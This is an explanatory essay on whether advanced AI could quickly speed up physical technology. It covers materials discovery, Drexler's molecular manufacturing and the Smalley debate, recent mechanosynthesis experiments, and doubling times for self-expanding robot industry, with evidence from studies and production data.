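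Current AI is also weaker at choosing measurements than at interpreting them. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's model Sonnet 5.5 on an artificial system whose law had a narrow feature that early data could miss. The model found the true law in all ten trials where it took at least three readings across that feature. But it had trouble deciding to look there, because a smooth curve already fitted the early data. The system had only three variables, and better tools might help, since the model couldn't run code. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends most on the skill of choosing what to measure.

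### From a predicted crystal to a factory product

Their argument works well for making a first sample. The A-Lab tried 355 recipes for 58 targets. With perfect choices, it would have needed at most 58 recipes, about a sixth as many. Working in parallel could speed things up far more. At the A-Lab's pace, one laboratory would take about 300 years to attempt all 380,000 of GNoME's stable crystals, but 300 laboratories could do it in about a year.

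Lifetime tests are harder to shorten, though researchers have shortened them in at least one case. A battery that takes four hours to charge and discharge needs more than five months to go through 1,000 cycles. In 2019 a team from Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute trained a model that used data from a battery cell's first 100 cycles to predict how long the cell would last, with an average error of about 9 per cent. The next year they used such predictions to find the best of 224 ways to charge a cell quickly. The search took 16 days, whereas testing every option to the end would have taken more than 500.

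That is a thirtyfold gain from quicker and better-chosen tests, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. But the team could train the model only because they had run 124 similar cells, most of them to the end of their lives. A cell made from a new crystal may wear out for a different reason, and researchers would then have to wait for the first batch to fail before they could train a model for it.

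Scaling up takes longer still. Japanese researchers made the first solar cell from a perovskite, a member of a large family of crystals, in 2009. Oxford PV shipped its first commercial perovskite panels in 2024. Chemists had promising crystals early on, but they had to stop them decaying in heat, damp and light, and then coat large areas evenly. Buyers expect a solar panel to last about 25 years. A standard industry test keeps panels at 85 °C and 85 per cent humidity for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, but passing it doesn't prove they will last 25 years outdoors. A much better chemist would have avoided many of the dead ends in those fifteen years, but would still have needed to test some panels outdoors and build a production line.

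The Materials Genome Initiative, which the US government launched in 2011, put the usual time from first research to first use at 10 to 20 years. In an illustrative 15-year case, finding and making the crystal might take three years, lifetime tests and redesign five, and building and approving a production line seven. If advanced AI made these stages 30, 5 and 2 times faster, the total would fall to about 4.6 years, including 3.5 for the production line. A mind that thought 10,000 times faster than that would save only another month or so on finding and making the crystal, so to shorten the total much further, it would have to find ways to test and build faster.

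### Where no experiment is needed

In mathematics, a computer can do all the work, including the final check. In September 2026, as DeBardeleben reports, OpenAI published a proof by as many as 10,000 agents that a solution to the equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time. In October it released 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Materials research also needs physical experiments, so 10,000 agents working on a new ceramic would spend most of their time waiting for samples to be fired in a furnace.

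DeBardeleben's best evidence of the pace is a table that mathematicians keep of the largest known networks in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are only a few steps apart. By 7 October 2026, people had broken records 192 times that year, across 80 of the table's 126 entries. Past record-keeping was patchy, so nobody can say exactly how much of the surge came from AI, but no physical science has seen a comparable one.

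*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that the fields that can most reduce the delay in checking results will speed up the most. Mathematicians and computer scientists can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Even they face a backlog, because some of OpenAI's manuscripts haven't been checked this way, and people still have to read and absorb the ones that have.

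More hypotheses are waiting to be tested in the laboratory sciences. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists in *AI in Science* (September 2026). The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments. The scientists came from online panels, so the survey may include too many keen users of AI.

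In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, says that computational fields can complete the whole cycle without leaving the computer. In the physical sciences and engineering, about a third of respondents said experiments or data collection held them back most. Radar Digital (2026) reports that Anthropic studied 207,000 research sessions with its Claude models and estimated that present AI could roughly double output in computational fields. Anthropic's highest estimate for AI's effect on scientific output was a 16-fold increase, and it also named laboratory work as the limit in biology and chemistry.

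More automated laboratories would help, but they are expensive. James Zou, who builds AI systems for research at Stanford, told Hall that these laboratories mostly handle certain chemistry experiments. They might also test a long backlog of ideas without finding much. Codreanu's team did not measure how good the untested ideas were, though he suspects many are worth pursuing. Nearly half of the scientists said AI was encouraging safer, more incremental projects in their own work, and a robot that tests only ideas of that kind is unlikely to find a room-temperature superconductor.

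## Building things atom by atom

To make a new crystal, chemists mix ingredients, heat them and rely on the atoms to arrange themselves. In molecular manufacturing, a proposal by the American engineer Eric Drexler, machines would instead build products by placing molecules in chosen positions. This comes closer than any other proposal to making anything at will. Drexler calculated that a factory small enough to fit on a desk could make computers, engine parts or another factory. Experimenters have recently placed carbon atoms mechanically, two at a time, so the basic step can work. They are still very far from building a factory, and nobody knows whether one could be as fast and reliable as Drexler calculated.

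### From Feynman to *Nanosystems*

The physicist Richard Feynman introduced the idea of building things atom by atom in a 1959 lecture, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, recounts his best-known calculation. At 100 atoms per bit, all the books ever written would fit into a cube about an eighth of a millimetre wide. Feynman knew this estimate was cautious, because DNA stores a bit in about 50 atoms. He also imagined factories building successively smaller factories until the smallest could arrange atoms.

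Drexler proposed building from molecules upwards. In a 1981 paper he argued that chemists who could design proteins could use them to build machinery that holds reactive molecules in position. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described tiny "assemblers" that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew out of his doctoral thesis, instead described fixed machinery inside a factory. Open Philanthropy, an American charitable funder, published a conversation in 2015 that stresses the difference between the two books, because a good objection to one may not apply to the other.

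### How the factory would work

In Drexler's factory, a conveyor would bring each molecule, already attached to a handle, to an arm. The arm would press the molecule's reactive end against a chosen spot on the product until a bond formed, then pull away and leave a few atoms behind. Drexler calls this mechanosynthesis. It would control where molecules react, whereas molecules in a flask collide at random and react wherever they can. The process would take place in a vacuum so that stray molecules could not interfere.

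Heat makes every part of the machine jitter. For an arm of stiffness *κ* at temperature *T*, the typical sideways error is

*σ* = √(*kT* / *κ*)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose the possible landing sites are a quarter of a nanometre apart, so that the tip goes wrong if it strays by more than half that distance. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre has a typical error of 0.064 nanometres and misses about one time in twenty. An arm ten times as stiff has a typical error of 0.020 nanometres and misses about once in a billion attempts. This is why Drexler wanted parts made of diamond and similar materials, which are far stiffer than proteins.

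Small machines can also work quickly. An arm a million times shorter, moving at the same speed, can complete a million times as many movements per second. In letters in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Drexler claimed that each device could perform a million reactions per second, with errors as rare as those in a computer's switches.

Larger arms would then join the small parts into bigger ones. In a later version by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, each stage joins eight blocks into one that is twice as wide, so it takes about thirty stages to get from a nanometre to a metre. The larger arms move more slowly but carry much more each time. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* lists natural gas, propane or acetylene as possible raw materials, and says the machine would also need electricity and cooling.

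*Nanosystems* describes a hypothetical factory that weighs about a kilogram and makes a kilogram of products in about an hour. The arithmetic is consistent. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. A device that places a million atoms a second places 3.6 billion in an hour, so the factory would need about 1.4 × 10^16 devices. Because the factory also weighs about a kilogram, each device and its share of the conveyors and casing could contain up to 3.6 billion atoms. The arm Drexler sketched needed only millions. It is uncertain whether any device could place a million atoms a second with almost no mistakes.

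### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

The best-known critic of the proposal was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that a reaction involves all the atoms around the new bond, so a machine would need many tiny fingers to control them. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would not all fit, which he called the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which a finger would bond to the atom it held and might be unable to let go.

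Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that make proteins in cells, bring whole molecules together in the right position without steering each atom separately, and each atom stays attached to its neighbours while the new bond forms. This answers the first objection well. The second objection, that the molecule would stick to the tool, is a real difficulty, but the tool only has to hold the molecule less firmly than the product does when the tool pulls away.

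Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, and living things cannot make silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond by other means. In his last letter, Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably.

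Smalley's claim about water was much weaker than his argument about the short list. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* quotes a 2004 letter in which Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse the water claim. The argument about the short list was stronger because Drexler had calculations but few experiments to counter it.

Congress asked the US National Research Council to examine the proposal, and the council published *Molecular Self-Assembly* in 2006. The report accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, but found that experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee noted that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how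 to build it. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the long-term designs.

The committee compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and with studies of space elevators. Tsiolkovsky was right, though the first satellite didn't go up until 54 years later, and nobody has built a space elevator.

### The argument from biology

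Cells already build with molecular machines, so machines of this general kind must be possible. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of algae, which are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. Their ribosomes can build a vast range of proteins from instructions. Some proteins work as motors, and one, kinesin, walks along fibres at up to 200 steps a second while carrying cargo.

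Biology also makes Drexler's production rate look less outlandish. His factory would take an hour to make its own weight, while a bacterial ribosome can make its own weight in protein in about 20 minutes. The ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second and weighs about as much as 23,000 of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that engineers could do much better than cells. Evolution works through small changes, nearly all of which have to be useful, or at least harmless, when they appear, so it can't easily build a machine that is useless until the last part is in place. Weak forces hold a folded protein in shape, which lets mutations change it gradually but leaves it much softer than diamond. Human engineers have already built aircraft that carry 10,000 times as much as the strongest birds and fly more than ten times as fast.

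Yudkowsky and Soares's most striking example is an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas, who writes about medical nanotechnology, designed on paper in 1998. It would store oxygen at high pressure in a tiny diamond or sapphire container and deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. They accept that this exact design might fail, but use it to show how far biology may be from the physical limits.

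Cells prove that molecular machines can follow instructions, copy themselves and build objects as large as whales. But those machines work in water, which helps proteins fold and brings parts together by random motion. They use a small set of building blocks and usually fail if they get too hot, dry or acidic. The physicist Richard Jones argued in his 2004 book *Soft Machines* that their softness is an advantage, because they use random motion, which Drexler's machines would have to resist. Cells are therefore little evidence that stiff machines can build diamond in a vacuum.

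Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using designed proteins to cross this gap. Proteins already help to make bone and wood, which are not protein, so designed ones might build the first tools for working with harder materials. Drexler proposed a similar plan in 1981. The idea seems reasonable, but no organism has completed the later steps, so the existence of life does not show that they are possible.

Self-copying machines would also need the right raw materials. The essay *grey goo is unlikely*, named after the fear that such machines might spread out of control, points out that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. A machine that relied on what it found outdoors would face the same problem, though a factory with a supply line could avoid it.

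### Why diamond proved so difficult

Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration tried to turn the proposal into a research programme in the early 2000s. They hoped to have large-scale mechanosynthesis working by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, investigated what had happened to the project.

The group's publications were all theoretical. In one, researchers simulated a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Two such tools could fuse if they touched, or one could pull hydrogen atoms off the other and become useless. When a tool with germanium in its tip pulled away from the surface, it took the carbon with it in four out of five simulations. In a later, more detailed simulation, it left the carbon behind every time. titotal doubted the later result, and there was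 no experiment to settle the matter.

The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few poor images. A microscope tip loses its sharp end when it hits something as hard as diamond, and the team had to move the tip to a metal sample to repair it. They also found it hard to prepare a clean, flat diamond surface. They had more success after switching to silicon, which is easier to clean and can be used to repair the tip.

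titotal's wider objection is to the hope that a superintelligence could design a nanofactory almost entirely by computation. Good approximations of how electrons behave can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Even a perfect simulation would not reveal that someone had contaminated the sample. At the pace of research in 2023, titotal guessed that a nanofactory would take at least 60 years, if anyone could build one at all.

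In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, replied that the relevant question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years, not how fast human research moves. He put the chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory at about 50 per cent, but the chance that it would use diamond-like materials at only about 5 per cent. titotal thought it over 95 per cent likely that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria was possible, but gave at most a 10 per cent chance to a diamond-based system that could build everything else. Both said they were guessing, but their estimates suggest they disagreed more about how long it would take than about what physics allows.

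### Carbon atoms on silicon

Scientists have moved single atoms with microscopes since 1989, when researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. In 2016 a team at Delft University of Technology stored a kilobyte by arranging more than 8,000 gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms. Most of this work slides atoms across a flat surface, but a nanofactory would have to pick atoms up, bond them firmly in place and build upwards.

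In May 2026 a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, reported the first convincing steps towards this. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026), which Merkle and Freitas co-wrote, describes how the researchers inverted the usual microscope arrangement. They stood tool molecules on a silicon surface and moved a flat-topped silicon chip above them. Each tool was a three-legged cage that held up a pair of carbon atoms, with an iodine atom as a protective cap.

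First the researchers used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip and the cap from the tool. Then they switched the voltage off and lowered the chip in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking an image after each step. When the carbon bonded to the silicon, they pulled the chip away, and the bond between the carbon and the tool broke. The carbon pair stayed on the chip in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent.

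They drew an X with nine pairs, and also made chains of four carbon atoms by adding new pairs to ones already in place. Building two of these chains side by side took four steps, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent. Multiplying these gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing all four without a mistake.

These results answer part of Smalley's argument. The reactions took place in a vacuum, without water or enzymes, and the tool released its cargo. But Smalley was right to warn about unwanted reactions. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), the same company tried the tool on bare silicon, and a carbon pair stayed in place in only 54 per cent of attempts. The tool often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. Most of the improvement over this result came from covering the surface with hydrogen, except at the target.

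Blue and colleagues then turned the unwanted reaction into a useful one. They replaced the germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened its legs, so that it held its carbon pair more firmly. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, and the researchers used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence. With only 163 attempts, the true failure rate could still be nearly 2 per cent.

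The experiments also support titotal's doubts about designing by computation alone. In a simple calculation, the bond that had to break was about 1.4 kilocalories per mole stronger than the one that had to hold. That slightly favored the carbon staying on the tool, yet it usually stayed on the chip. Cowie and colleagues reproduced the right outcome with a fuller simulation of the tool and surface. But the difference between the bonds was smaller than the usual error in such calculations, so only an experiment could show which would break.

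A useful machine would need far higher reliability. One of Drexler's designs, a planetary gear, has about 3,500 atoms. Adding them in pairs would take 1,750 steps, and if each step succeeded 93 per cent of the time, the chance of finishing without a mistake would be about 1 in 10^55. For half the gears to be built without a mistake, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 2,500 steps. Correcting mistakes during assembly would help, and Blue and colleagues have done this by removing a stray silicon atom.

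Heat would make this harder. The team placed carbon at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and an arm of the same stiffness would typically jitter nearly nine times as much at room temperature. Each tool also delivers its carbon only once before the researchers switch to a fresh one, while a factory would need tools it could reload millions of times.

The results come from a company that hopes to sell the technology and treats its data as intellectual property. Other laboratories should repeat them, but the images and the large number of attempts make the central result believable. That result also makes titotal's description of the field as fairly dead outdated, though the work was on silicon rather than diamond.

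### DNA structures and designed proteins

Self-assembly is much faster, because billions of copies can form at once in a test tube. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, about 200 short strands of DNA fold one long strand into a chosen shape. Researchers have used it to make boxes and flasks, as well as devices that carried drugs to tumours in mice. In 2018 a team in Munich built a DNA arm about 25 nanometres long and used electric fields to swing it between positions within milliseconds.

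DNA is soft, however, and DNA structures usually position attached molecules only to within a few nanometres, many times the width of an atom. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) also lists stability, large-scale production and safety in the body as unsolved problems. Open Philanthropy counts neither DNA origami nor scanning microscopes as atomically precise manufacturing, because they cannot make large objects to a programmed design.

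AI has helped most with proteins. Programs that predict protein shapes made it easier to check designs, and newer ones, such as RFdiffusion from David Baker's laboratory, generate designs directly. In 2025 Baker's team reported enzymes designed from scratch that carry out a multi-step reaction. Once a design works, bacteria or yeast can produce the protein in large tanks. But proteins are soft, and nobody has yet used designed proteins to build a hard material atom by atom.

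| Method | Speed | Scale so far | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical placement with a microscope | Probably minutes per placement | 18 carbon atoms in one pattern | Slow, very cold, and each tool works once |
| DNA structures | Minutes to days for a whole batch | Billions of copies, mostly under 100 nanometres wide | Soft, with positions accurate to nanometres |
| AI-designed proteins | About 20 amino acids a second per ribosome | Large tanks of identical molecules | Soft, and made from few building blocks |
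| Drexler's proposed factory | A million placements a second per device | A kilogram an hour from about 10^16 devices | Nobody has built one |

A single microscope placing one pair of carbon atoms every ten minutes would take about 5 × 10^20 years to build a kilogram, and adding more microscopes would not make up for that. DNA and proteins already exist in huge numbers but lack the microscope's precision. Drexler's plan depends on molecular machines building more molecular machines, which would take about 54 doublings to get from one device to 10^16.

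AI can also operate the microscopes. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, an AI system moved molecules one at a time to build a structure with electronic properties that researchers had chosen in advance. Adrien (2026) reports in *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* that the system worked for more than 25 hours. This spares a scientist a lot of tedious work, but one of Drexler's devices would make about 90 billion placements in the same time.

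### What AI changes

Drexler thinks AI has removed the obstacle that held up his 1981 plan. His *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (2024) describes forty years of disappointing progress in protein design until machine learning brought a breakthrough. He now expects designed proteins to lead to better machinery, and then to several further generations of materials and devices. He admits the chain is long, but writes that "Design will again be the bottleneck, and AI will again set the pace." He adds that these prospects matter less than they might seem, because AI will also expand what people can make with ordinary robots and automated research.

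Better design clearly helps. Blue and colleagues changed a small part of a molecule and got a much more reliable tool. But somebody still had to make the molecule, prepare a clean surface and try the tool many times. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the problem to take mostly thinking, with a fairly short period of testing. The experiments so far give little support to that view, but they were run by people, and an advanced AI might have found the better tool sooner.

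Someone with enough knowledge could very likely build molecular machines that do useful things no cell can do. Cells show that programmable molecular factories can exist, and the work on silicon shows that a machine can make strong bonds at chosen places without water. The evidence is much weaker for a factory that makes almost any product, and weaker still for Drexler's figures on speed and reliability. The National Research Council's verdict on those figures still holds after twenty years. The list of reactions that work mechanically has grown since Smalley wrote, but it is still short.

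The pace depends largely on how long each generation of machines takes to build and test. Nobody knows how many generations Drexler's path would need, but suppose it needs five. At two years each, the path would take ten years. If automated laboratories cut each generation to six months, it would take two and a half. Gao (2026), in *专家共议原子级制造 10年内或将迎来产业发展新浪潮*, reports that the physicist Song Fengqi expects atomic-scale manufacturing to begin spreading through industry within ten years, but his examples are things like single-layer films and gentler ways to machine chips.

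Molecular manufacturing has an advantage over medicine in that each generation of tools could speed up testing of the next. Someone with a working molecular arm could try thousands of reactions in the time it now takes to try one with a microscope. Most of the waiting would therefore come early, while researchers still depended on large microscopes and ordinary chemistry. Advanced AI might get through that stage in years, but no result so far shows that it would. A tool that reloads itself and works thousands of times at room temperature would be much better evidence than another simulation of a molecular factory.

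## Factories that build more factories

Some projects that proponents imagine, such as warming a planet, might take more machinery than the world now has. One proposal for supplying it is self-expanding industry, in which robots, factories and power plants make more of themselves with little human labour. Drexler hoped molecular machines would grow this way, but the growth could also start with ordinary motors and steel. Self-expanding industry is almost certainly possible in principle, because human industry already makes all its own machines. It is less clear whether robots could do this without millions of workers, and how fast they could do it.

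### The arithmetic of doubling

If an industry doubles at a steady rate, then

time = doubling time × log₂(target / start)

Going from one million robots to ten billion is a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13 doublings. That takes about 13 years if each doubling takes one year, and about 65 years if each takes five. The target matters much less, since aiming for a hundred billion robots would add only 3.3 doublings. Most disagreement about the pace is therefore about the doubling time and how long anyone could sustain it.

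### From von Neumann to a factory on the Moon

The mathematician John von Neumann began working on self-copying machines in the 1940s. As Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) explain in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, he imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts that follows a tape of instructions to assemble a second machine, then copies the tape into it. This design answered a common objection, that a self-copying machine would need a full description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever. The tape needn't describe itself, because the machine can copy it the way a photocopier copies a page. Von Neumann later proved that self-copying works on an abstract grid of squares, each with 29 possible states. Unlike the machine in the sea of parts, a real factory would have to make its parts from rock.

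In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team designed a factory on the Moon that would build more factories. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a "seed" of 100 tons, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried. Robots would melt lunar soil into slabs for a floor and dig up more soil around the edge. A chemical plant would extract the useful elements, and other machines would cast parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The team assumed that the seed could make its own weight in new machinery each year.

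Freitas and Zachary calculated that the factory's output could reach about a million tons a year after ten years, and more than four billion tons after eighteen, roughly the output of all human industry at the time. Their formula makes output more than double each year, because every machine helps to build the next one and so new machines start work sooner. If output only doubled each year after a year of setting up, it would be about 51,000 tons after ten years and 13 million after eighteen, some 300 times less than their eighteen-year figure.

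The factory would also need closure, meaning the ability to make every part it contains. Making a part may require a new tool, whose own parts may require further tools. If each part adds an average of 0.9 new parts to the list of parts to make, the list grows to ten times its original length and stops, but if each adds one or more, it never ends. Earlier studies of factories in space estimated closure at 90 to 96 per cent. People on Earth would supply the rest as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

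A lunar factory would have to process much more soil to obtain the last few per cent of its materials. Freitas and Zachary estimated that it could obtain over 90 per cent by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery. Obtaining everything would take 45 kilograms for a simple factory that used 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 for one that used 84, as American industry did. But if the factory imported the rest, the imports would grow as fast as it did. At four billion tons a year, even 4 per cent would mean launching 160 million tons of parts from Earth annually.

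NASA never built the factory, and Freitas and Zachary admitted that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. A later plan, *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), starts with equipment that is controlled from Earth and can copy only part of itself. It would land as little as 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years. By the end, the industry might weigh anything from 156 tonnes, with 60 humanoid robots, to 40,000 tonnes, with 100,000 of them. The range is wide because small differences in the growth rate compound over 20 years.

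### The industrial explosion

In 2025, Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might change the world, applied the idea to industry on Earth, where a new factory can buy parts it can't make itself from the existing economy. *The industrial explosion*, the group's paper, describes three stages in which AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and finally molecular manufacturing takes over.

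Forethought thinks output might rise about tenfold in the first stage. It points to studies in which the very best manual workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as average ones, and firms near the top produce 1.7 to 3.7 times as much as typical ones. If AI could bring everyone up to that level, and more people moved into physical work, the gains would multiply. This seems optimistic, because the best firms often have better machines and locations as well as better managers, and advice through a headset can't supply machines or locations.

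For the second stage, Forethought estimates how quickly robots could double in number with today's physical technology and unlimited AI to control them. One method compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers added value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and equipment, so reinvesting all of it would have doubled their capital in about two years. Forethought thinks better management by AI could cut that to a year or less. But the doubling time would be longer if the estimate included the mines, railways and power stations that factories depend on. A power company, for example, needs several dollars' worth of equipment to add one dollar of value a year.

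The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back the cost of building it. A simple calculation gives five months. Forethought raises this to between one and two years, because a rapidly growing fleet would run short of other equipment, then halves that estimate because AI would replace expensive human planning. Forethought trusts this method less than the first. It also gives slightly different conclusions, "about one year" in one place and "a few years" in another. At those rates, 13 doublings would take 13 years or about 40.

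Forethought expects the doublings to speed up, because manufacturers usually cut costs as they gain experience. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and all 13 take less than six years. A minimum time for each round would lengthen the total, as in Ord's argument about self-improving AI. If no doubling could take less than six months, all 13 would take eight years.

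Forethought uses animals to estimate the limit on how fast factories could double. In good conditions a rat population can double in about six weeks, and fruit flies can double in days. In the podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, both researchers at Forethought, discuss the case for weekly doublings. Animals show that complex machines with brains can copy themselves quickly. But rats reproduce using food that other organisms have already made, while an industrial economy also has to produce materials such as steel. Forethought accepts that fruit flies may be too limited to rebuild an economy.

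### The fastest growth on record

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects cases in which a sudden need forced manufacturers to expand. The wartime rows below give doubling times calculated from the paper's yearly growth figures.

| What grew | Doubling time | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber output, Second World War | 5 months | Almost nothing |
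| US tank output, Second World War | 6 months | A small industry, plus converted factories |
| US fighter aircraft output, Second World War | 8 months | An existing industry |
| Humanoid robot output, 2022 to 2025 | 6 months | A few hundred or thousand machines |
| World solar capacity, 2010 to 2024 | About 2.4 years | 40 gigawatts |
| Industrial robots in use, to 2025 | Just under 7 years | Over two million machines |

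The wartime figures show how fast one product can grow when the rest of the economy supports it. Car factories switched to tanks, and steel that would have gone into refrigerators went into ships. The American economy as a whole grew by only about three quarters between 1940 and 1944, and part of that growth came from millions of unemployed people finding work. Self-expanding industry would have to double everything at once, including the steelworks, and no national economy has come close to doing that every year.

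Robots have also been helping to build robots for decades. In 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc announced a plant in which robots would make other robots with only about 100 supervisors. Automatic assembly hasn't caused explosive growth, because people still do much of the work of making parts, building plants and installing machines, and because today's robots can do only some jobs. Advanced AI could change the second of these more easily than the first.

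### Robots at the end of 2026

Most working robots are still arms that repeat a programmed movement. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, which raised the number in use by 9 per cent. The federation expects annual installations to grow only moderately, to 806,000 in 2029.

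Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, but counts vary widely. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two other worldwide counts, 19,100 and just over 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's figure of more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of another Chinese body put China's shipments above 40,000. Denain and Rivière add that most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, so the growth is weak evidence of demand for their work.

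The robots do best at one narrow job in one place. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots made by Aitu that separate pieces of fabric for sewing. Aitu reports a 97 per cent success rate with one type of fabric and product, so a person would still have to step in for about three pieces in every hundred. Another company's robot cut the time for tapping holes in seat-belt parts from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. Aitu's general manager said the robots still cannot run a whole production process without people. In August, Carscoops gave a similar verdict in the headline *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

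Aitu estimates that one of its robots could pay for itself in about 18 months. That is within Forethought's range of one to two years, but Aitu sells the robots, and its estimate leaves out the mines and factories needed to make them.

Robots do worse in unfamiliar places. The American company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 homes they had never seen, where they had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they finished 56 per cent of the trials. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour finished 9 per cent. Data and software made most of that difference, which suggests that advanced AI could improve robots' abilities quickly. Robot software can be copied overnight, though factories still have to build each new body.

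### Parts, mines and power

Denain and Rivière looked for the parts of humanoid robots that would run out first. The tightest limit is on precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, while cameras and batteries are plentiful. Factories make about three million of one important type of reducer a year, and a humanoid needs about six, so the world could build roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. Making reducers doesn't require the extreme cleanliness of a chip factory, and Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could expand output 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand suddenly soared.

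Builders can finish a new robot factory in six to nine months in China, but usually take two years or more in Western countries. Denain and Rivière imagine that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could then clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that people run the expansion without help from robots, so advanced AI might expand production faster. Even at ten million a year, making ten billion robots would take a thousand years without further growth.

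Chip production is harder to expand than gear production. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that even AI that did all computer-based office work at ten times human speed may not greatly speed up the growth of advanced chip production over the next decade. A leading chip factory takes years to build, and each wafer spends about three months passing through it. The factory also needs lithography machines with mirrors from Zeiss, which relies on many unwritten techniques to make them. But manufacturers already make advanced chips for more than a billion phones a year. If each robot needed as many chips as ten phones, that would be enough for 100 million robots a year, so gears would probably run short well before chips did.

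Raw materials could also slow growth. S&P Global (2026) reports warnings that shortages of copper, lithium and rare earths could delay the mass production of humanoid robots. If each robot contained five kilograms of copper, ten billion would need 50 million tonnes, or a little over two years of the world's present mine output. Their factories and power lines would need much more. Typical ore is well under 1 per cent copper, and when that share falls by half, miners have to crush about twice as much rock to get the same amount of copper.

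Forethought replies that material shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or mined more efficiently. It adds that the human body shows how much a machine can do with common elements such as carbon and oxygen. This is a good argument that enough material exists, but a weaker one that it could be mined quickly enough. Past economies took decades to double, which left time to open mines, and a new mine has typically taken more than 15 years to go from discovery to production. Robots could dig faster and AI could find ore sooner, but much of the delay comes from permits and finance.

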